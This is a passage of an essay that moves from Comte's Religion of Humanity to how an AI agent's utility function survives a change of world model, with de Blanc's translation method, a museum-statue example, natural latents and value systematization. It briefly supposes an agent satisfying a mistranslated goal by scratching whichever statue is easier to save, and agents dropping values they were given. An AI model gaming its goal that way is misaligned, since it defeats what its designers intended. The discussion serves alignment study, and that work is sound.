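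Generosity and volunteering are also poor measures of whether anyone misses God. The Week's *Is devout faith a blessing — or curse?* describes some people who can find secular life liberating and others who still long for a God they can't believe in. One of the latter is the American essayist George Scialabba, who lost the Catholic faith he had learned in Opus Dei. A doctor reported that the pieces of Scialabba's life "never came back together". His case shows how severe the loss can be, but not how much of it was the loss of someone he loved, because his religion had also made his whole life comprehensible to him. Another system of belief could, in principle, have done the same.

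### Comte's Religion of Humanity

The French philosopher Auguste Comte tried to provide what a religion provides without its God. By his own account he had stopped believing in God by the age of fourteen, but he thought society still needed much of what the Catholic Church had provided. In the 1850s he set out a Religion of Humanity, which the biologist T. H. Huxley called "Catholicism minus Christianity". It had priests, daily prayers, nine sacraments and a calendar of thirteen months named after figures such as Moses, Homer and Shakespeare.

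Comte used a method much like functional recovery, replacing the parts of Catholicism one at a time. He offered guidance through the rule "live for others" and a priesthood educated in the sciences, and company through public festivals and ceremonies for birth, marriage, retirement and other stages of life. These replacements could work for anyone who joined, because people can teach one another and celebrate together whether or not God exists. Comte's church never attracted many members, but that doesn't show the functions couldn't be recovered, since people can also find guidance and company without joining a church.

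Comte was less successful with consolation. He taught that the dead live on in the good they did and in the memories of the living, and seven years after a death his priests were to judge whether the person deserved a permanent place in Humanity. Ruth could take some comfort in remembering her brother and in the lives he had improved. But she had believed that he was alive and that she would see him again, and Comte did not offer her that.

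Comte proposed worshipping Humanity, which he called the Great Being, instead of God. It consists of the people of the past, present and future who contribute to human life, and he was willing to include helpful animals. He thought Humanity had one advantage over God as an object of devotion, because it could not exist without its worshippers' help, while an all-powerful God gains nothing from that help. This would appeal to a believer who had mainly wanted to be of service.

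Neither Rabi'a's love for God nor Ruth's was based on God needing her. Humanity could not listen to Ruth in the mornings, but it is a particular thing rather than a kind, so she could come to love it for its own sake. That would be a new love, though, just as falling in love with another person would be.

Comte's private devotions suggest that he too felt he needed someone more particular. He had fallen in love with a writer, Clotilde de Vaux, who died in 1846, and for the rest of his life he prayed to her every day, kneeling before the armchair where she used to sit. He did not believe she could hear him, but like Mei, he was addressing a woman who had existed and whom he remembered.

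## An artificial agent that must protect one particular statue

Comte could pray to Clotilde de Vaux without defining what made her the woman he had loved, but the designer of an artificial agent may have to be more explicit. Suppose a museum owns a marble statue and an exact copy of it, and wants a machine to save the original if there is a fire. The designer gives the machine a world model in which the statues are two different objects, and a utility function that assigns 1 to outcomes in which the original survives and 0 to outcomes in which only the copy does. When the machine later learns a better world model, whether it still tries to save the original depends on how it translates its utility function into the new model.

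An agent whose new model records only patterns can't prefer an original to its copy. De Blanc's method lets us calculate what such an agent would do. It also shows that an agent can go wrong when its new model distinguishes the two statues.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world enters its next state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. For each action *x*, a table T*ˣ* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models have the same actions and the same possible readings, because the agent's body hasn't changed.

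The agent needs a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old. This map can be uncertain. For example, it might match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The agent then values the new state at the probability-weighted average of the old states' utilities. De Blanc writes the translated utility function as U∘φ.

To choose φ, he adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict what an action will do in the new model by translating its state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the result back. De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It is 0 when two probability distributions are the same, and infinite when the approximation rules out something that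 can happen. He looks for the maps that minimise

Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which fits neither his description nor the sizes of the tables.)

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. To map the new corridor onto the old one, de Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best map matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places, with probabilities of 0.503 and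 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still goes there, as most people would expect. The method works here, but de Blanc calls it ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

He requires that φ depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. This is sensible because a learned model may have arbitrary labels, and two states shouldn't be matched just because both are numbered 3. He also requires that if the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should be an isomorphism, meaning an exact match between them. In the corridor, structure is enough to identify the right-hand end, since the agent can see when it is there and can't move any further right.

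### Two statues with the same structure

The following example applies de Blanc's method to identical objects, which he does not discuss. After the fire, the old model has two possible states. In state *a* the original has survived, and in state *b* the copy has. The utility function assigns 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*. Whatever the agent does next, the surviving statue remains, so each state leads only to itself. The sensor reading is "a statue" in both states.

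Suppose the new model also has two such states, *c* and *d*. φ can match *c* with *a* and *d* with *b*, or *c* with *b* and *d* with *a*. In either case, each model simulates the other perfectly and the score is 0. Both maps are isomorphisms, so de Blanc's second requirement does not favour either. But the agent values *c* at 1 and *d* at 0 under the first map, and the reverse under the second. Only the labels distinguished the original from the copy, and the method does not use them. A search from a random starting point is equally likely to find either map, so the agent has an even chance of guarding the copy with complete confidence.

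Now suppose the new model has a single state, *s*, in which a statue survives. Both old states have to translate into *s*. In the other direction, φ matches *s* with *a* with probability *p* and with *b* with probability 1 − *p*. The old model can simulate the new one without error, and the sensor readings agree, so the only cost comes from using the new model to simulate the old:

1. If the agent starts in *a*, the old model predicts *a* with certainty.
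2. If it translates *a* into *s*, predicts *s* and translates back, it gets *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*.
3. The divergence between these predictions is 1 × ln(1/*p*), or −ln *p*.
4. If it starts in *b*, the divergence is −ln(1 − *p*) by the same reasoning.

The cost for each action is therefore

−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*) = −ln[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* = 1/2, so the penalty is lowest there, at 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. At *p* = 0.9 it is about 2.41, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The agent therefore values *s* at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, whichever statue it saved.

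This can change what the agent does. Suppose the original is upstairs, where rescuing it would do damage worth 0.2, and the copy is by the door, where rescuing it would do damage worth 0.1.

| Statue the agent rescues | Value in the old model | Value in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| The copy | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

The agent used to prefer the original by a wide margin, and now it takes the copy. (If we add the moment before the fire and the two rescues to both models, the extra terms are symmetrical too, and *p* is still 1/2.) The even split did no harm in the corridor because both inner places had a utility of 0, but here it averages the utility of the original, the only thing the museum cared about, with that of the copy.

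A stricter definition of translation would at least reveal the problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) requires a linear translation to convert one ontology's features of a situation exactly into the other's. No such translation exists from the one-state model to the old model, since a single input would have to produce two different outputs. This result is more useful to the museum because the designer can tell the agent to consult a curator when it finds no translation. An agent that calculates a value of 0.5 has no obvious reason to consult anybody. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, also allows that there may be no sensible way to update a utility function for a new world model.

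Another suggested improvement would make things worse. One reader of de Blanc's paper proposed that agents should favour symmetric utility functions, meaning ones that stay the same when states are rearranged in a way that doesn't affect how the agent's actions work. This is reasonable for an agent that has no reason to prefer north to south. But swapping *a* and *b* is such a rearrangement, so the agent would have a reason to value the two statues equally even before it changed its world model.

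### Why functional recovery has the same blind spot

If the agent tries functional recovery instead, it might settle on a purpose for the original, such as attracting visitors or giving students something to draw, even though the museum valued the statue for its own sake. The copy serves these purposes equally well, so the agent would give either statue the full value of 1. De Blanc's method gives each 0.5, but under either method the agent is indifferent between the original and the copy.

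The two methods are alike because de Blanc identifies a state by its place in the model, which is roughly its function. But that place also depends on how the world can get into the state, and two states with exactly the same effects can have different causes. This makes his method easier to repair than functional recovery, which uses only a thing's effects.

### Marks and beliefs

The simplest repair is to find a mark that only one statue has. If only the original has a scratch on its base, the sensors give different readings in *a* and *b*, and a map that swaps the statues makes false predictions about the scratch. Even a very faint difference would break the tie, since the correct map would have the lower score.

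But an exact copy would have the same scratch, and a less exact copy could acquire one later, possibly from the agent itself. If the agent's translated goal is for a statue with a scratch to survive, it can achieve this by scratching whichever statue is easier to save.

*Pointing to a Flower* describes a similar difficulty in defining one particular flower in terms of low-level physics. One attempt draws a boundary around the flower, then defines the flower as all cells with roughly the same DNA as those inside, plus anything within a few microns of those cells. This fails because some plants are clones of one another and so have nearly the same DNA. It also fails if a scientist enlarges the flower for microscopy in a way that bursts its cells, since we would still call it the same flower.

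The museum could instead keep a certificate in its safe that records where the original stands. Copying the statue doesn't copy the certificate. But someone can move the statues without updating the certificate, or forge a certificate, and a certificate can be as doubtful as the affidavit for Lincoln's hat. The agent should therefore treat it as evidence about which statue is the original. To do this, it needs a new model that includes a fact about which statue is the original, and the one-state model doesn't.

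Another repair is to match the agent's present beliefs as well as the behaviour of the models. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it saved the original. If it is also 90% sure that the new model is in state *c*, then matching *c* with *a* preserves its belief, whereas matching *c* with *b* would leave it 10% sure. A penalty for changing beliefs would therefore break the tie in favour of matching *c* with *a*.

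But the agent needs some reason to be 90% sure of *c*. The states *c* and *d* look alike, and if the new model contains nothing about how each came about, the agent should think them equally likely. Both maps then fit its old belief equally badly. It could transfer its old confidence to *c* only by assuming that *c* corresponds to *a*, which is what it was trying to find out.

With the one-state model, the penalty distorts the agent's goal. If we add D(0.9, 0.1 ‖ *p*, 1 − *p*) to the cost for a single action, the best value of *p* is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The agent then values *s* at 0.63 in every future fire, including one in which it carries out the copy, because it was 90% sure about one rescue.

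### Following the statue from a known place and time

People usually tell identical things apart by keeping track of them. As with the *View of Delft*, we could define the original statue as whatever lies at the end of a continuous path through space and time that starts on a particular pedestal at noon on a particular day.

De Blanc's method can use such a path without labels. Suppose both models include a state before the fire, with one statue upstairs and the other by the door. In the old model the original is upstairs, so carrying out the upstairs statue leads to *a*. In the new model the same action leads to *c*. Any map that matches *c* with *b* makes a false prediction about that action, so the method gives it an infinite penalty. After the rescue, *c* and *d* still look alike and have the same effects, but the agent can tell them apart by how it reached them.

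This fails if the path doesn't go back far enough. Suppose the old model also contains a state in which the original was by the door from the start. We can then swap the two starting arrangements along with the two outcomes, and every prediction stays the same. To avoid this, the path should start when there is only one candidate, ideally before the copy was made. At that time there was one statue in the building, and the copy was later made somewhere else from different marble.

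The agent must also be able to follow the statue's path. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested AI models on videos in which they had to track objects they could not tell apart by appearance. In March 2026 the leading models did little better than chance. The paper also gives theoretical grounds for thinking that a model with a fixed number of processing layers is limited in how well it can do such tasks unless it writes out intermediate steps. A museum's agent should therefore probably keep a running record of where each statue goes, instead of trying to work it out at the end of the video. If it loses track anyway, one of the statues is still the original, and the agent can look for other evidence of which one.

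Other failures concern the path itself. It may branch, as Peter's did when he became two people, or have a gap, as when restorers take a statue apart, store the pieces in different cities and replace some before reassembling it. The designer could write rules for these cases, but would first have to decide what the museum cares about.

A physics without persisting objects creates a deeper difficulty. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who can observe such a world only through two sensors. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, sensor B would fire exactly 100 steps after sensor A on only 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suppose that an object, which they call a glider, travels from A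 to B. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on, and the cells don't travel with it.

If the scientists had loved one particular glider, they could still define it by its path, following the chain of causes from the pattern at each step to the pattern at the next, a little further along. But suppose two gliders in a world like this collided and formed a jumble of live cells, and two gliders that were exactly alike came out. A complete record of every cell at every step might not determine which one the scientists had loved.

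Marble statues do not dissolve into one another, so any physics that accounts for them will probably allow a causal chain from the statue on its pedestal to the statue today. But the agent's new model may leave out that chain if prediction doesn't require it. The agent could then rely on a log of its own actions and sensor readings, since these are the same in both models. It would have to value histories instead of present states, as an agent that wants to keep All Souls must, and assign a value of 1 to any history in which it carried the upstairs statue out. This works only if nobody switches the statues when the agent isn't watching.

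### Which concepts a new model is bound to contain

Matching by structure can succeed on a much larger scale than de Blanc's corridor. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between systems that represent texts as lists of numbers. They had no examples of the same text in both systems, but their translations were close to the correct ones, even between systems with different designs and training data. This presumably works because few texts have an exact double, so each has its own pattern of similarities to the rest. The two statues are unusual in having exactly the same pattern.

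It would help to know in advance which concepts will survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this. They consider two agents with different models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between these parts with latent variables, which are things the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. The first agent can be certain that the second agent's latent variables determine its own latent variable, Λ, if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

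- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, and X₂ tells us nothing more about X₁.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. We can estimate it from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part give us almost no further information about those of a distant part.

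The conditions are sufficient because any information fully present in both X₁ and X₂ has to go through whatever connects them, so every complete explanation of the connection must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable. The first agent can be sure of recovering Λ in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. The two agents can be a scientist with an old theory and another with a new one, so the result applies to changes of world model.

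Suppose Λ is the fact about which statue survived, X₁ is what the sensors report in the first week after the fire, and X₂ is what they report in the second. The reports are the same whichever statue survived. If each statue was equally likely to survive, X₁ leaves the full one bit of uncertainty about Λ, so the statue's identity fails the redundancy condition completely. The statue's shape meets the condition, because either week's reports are enough to determine it. A new model that predicts the reports must therefore contain the shape but can leave out the identity. An agent could adopt the one-state model this way and still predict everything it will see correctly.

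An earlier explanatory post, also called *Natural Latents*, uses the two conditions to explain why we treat a wooden chair as one object. The chair's geometry is a natural latent over time, since we can observe it on any day. Its position and orientation at a given moment are a natural latent over its parts, since we can roughly infer where the other legs are from the position of one. But an exact copy has the same geometry, and we can't infer where the chair was yesterday from its position at a single moment.

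The guarantee may not cover the statue's identity, even though that identity resembles one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In the example, one component of a system almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest becomes scrambled, and the conserved component is approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. Being the original is conserved in the same way in the old model. But the guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about the first and last states, which are hidden states of the old model that the new one may not contain.

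Records are more promising. Suppose the museum's ledger and a newspaper's archive both show whether the original is upstairs or by the door. If each is right 99.9% of the time, either one alone leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of their theorem, which implies that a model that fully explains the connection between the two records can leave at most twice that much, or about 0.023 bits. If each record were right only 95% of the time, the limit would be about 0.57 bits, and more than half of the initial uncertainty could remain.

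This suggests that a famous statue is easier to carry into a new world model than Cohen's eraser, whose history hardly anyone recorded. But it guarantees only that the new model will contain what the records have in common. If a thief switched the statues before anybody wrote anything down, the ledger and the archive could agree perfectly and both describe the copy, much as museums and critics agreed that Van Meegeren's forged *Emmaus* was a Vermeer.

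*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime as examples of latent variables that people value. The post calls natural latents a low-level tool and says researchers would still have to construct most everyday concepts from them.

Friends are the individuals among these examples, and they are easier to identify than the statue. A friend's face, voice or memories alone can show who she is, because no one else has them. But a replica from Parfit's machine would have all of them, and a translation that relied on them would transfer Nina's love to Peter's replica without any sign that something might be wrong.

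### Whether care for individuals stays basic

The agent might also come to prefer a simpler value to its attachment to the statue. *Value systematization* is the process by which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone with many ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian and care mainly about total welfare. The post compares this with how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. It describes a trade-off between simplicity and preserving the values the agent already has, which it calls conservatism.

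In a discussion of this idea, a critic imagined an agent that has a perfect world model from the start and loves two people, Alice and Bob. When the agent thinks about politics, it may find it convenient to promote everyone's welfare, since Alice and Bob will benefit from a thriving economy. But it still loves only Alice and Bob, and values everyone else's welfare only as a means. The critic thought that people come to value humanity as an end partly because they forget which of their aims were means, and that an ideal agent would not forget this.

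A defender of systematization agreed about this agent but denied that real agents are like it, because their world models are incomplete. This leaves their values poorly defined in many situations, where simpler values can give clearer answers. The two also discussed a person who starts by valuing a particular gear, which happens to drive a piston, and ends up valuing whichever gear drives the piston, so that a copy would do. The critic objected that if this person had meant the gear that drives the piston all along, their value hasn't changed. Similarly, if you discover that you have the wrong account number for a friend you are about to pay, you correct the number and still want to pay the same friend.

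The defender replied that no mistake is necessary. If the gear constantly repairs itself with new atoms, there may be no clear line between this gear and another, while "the gear that drives the piston" remains easy to define. The critic accepted that this could happen, but only to an agent that cared more about simplicity than about the gear, and pointed out that the simplest option would be to have no values at all.

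I think the critic is right that simplicity alone doesn't give the museum's agent a reason to stop caring about the original. If its new model still contains the statue's path, the old value is still well defined, and an agent that starts to value any statue of that shape has changed its values. If the new model has no paths, the defender's argument is stronger, because the agent has to evaluate situations that its old value doesn't cover, and "a statue of this shape" may be the simplest description available.

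There are also reasons to expect pressure in that direction. According to *Value systematization*, what counts as a simple value depends on the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. Wentworth and Lorell's result implies that a good predictive model must contain the statue's shape but may not need its identity. The agent would then have to store the identity only to value it. The post adds that once an agent has systematized most of its values, one that doesn't fit will seem disproportionately complex, and the agent could simplify its values a great deal by dropping it. If an agent looks after a thousand objects because it values cultural heritage, and one statue for the statue's own sake, its concern for that statue would be an exception of this kind.

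The post also describes movement in the other direction, which it calls value concretization. Someone may begin by caring about friendship in general and gradually come to care mainly about certain friends. The post also suggests that early advanced AI systems may be more conservative than people, because they have less need to keep their minds small. Such an agent could keep a long log of where one statue has been, even if the log never helped it predict anything.
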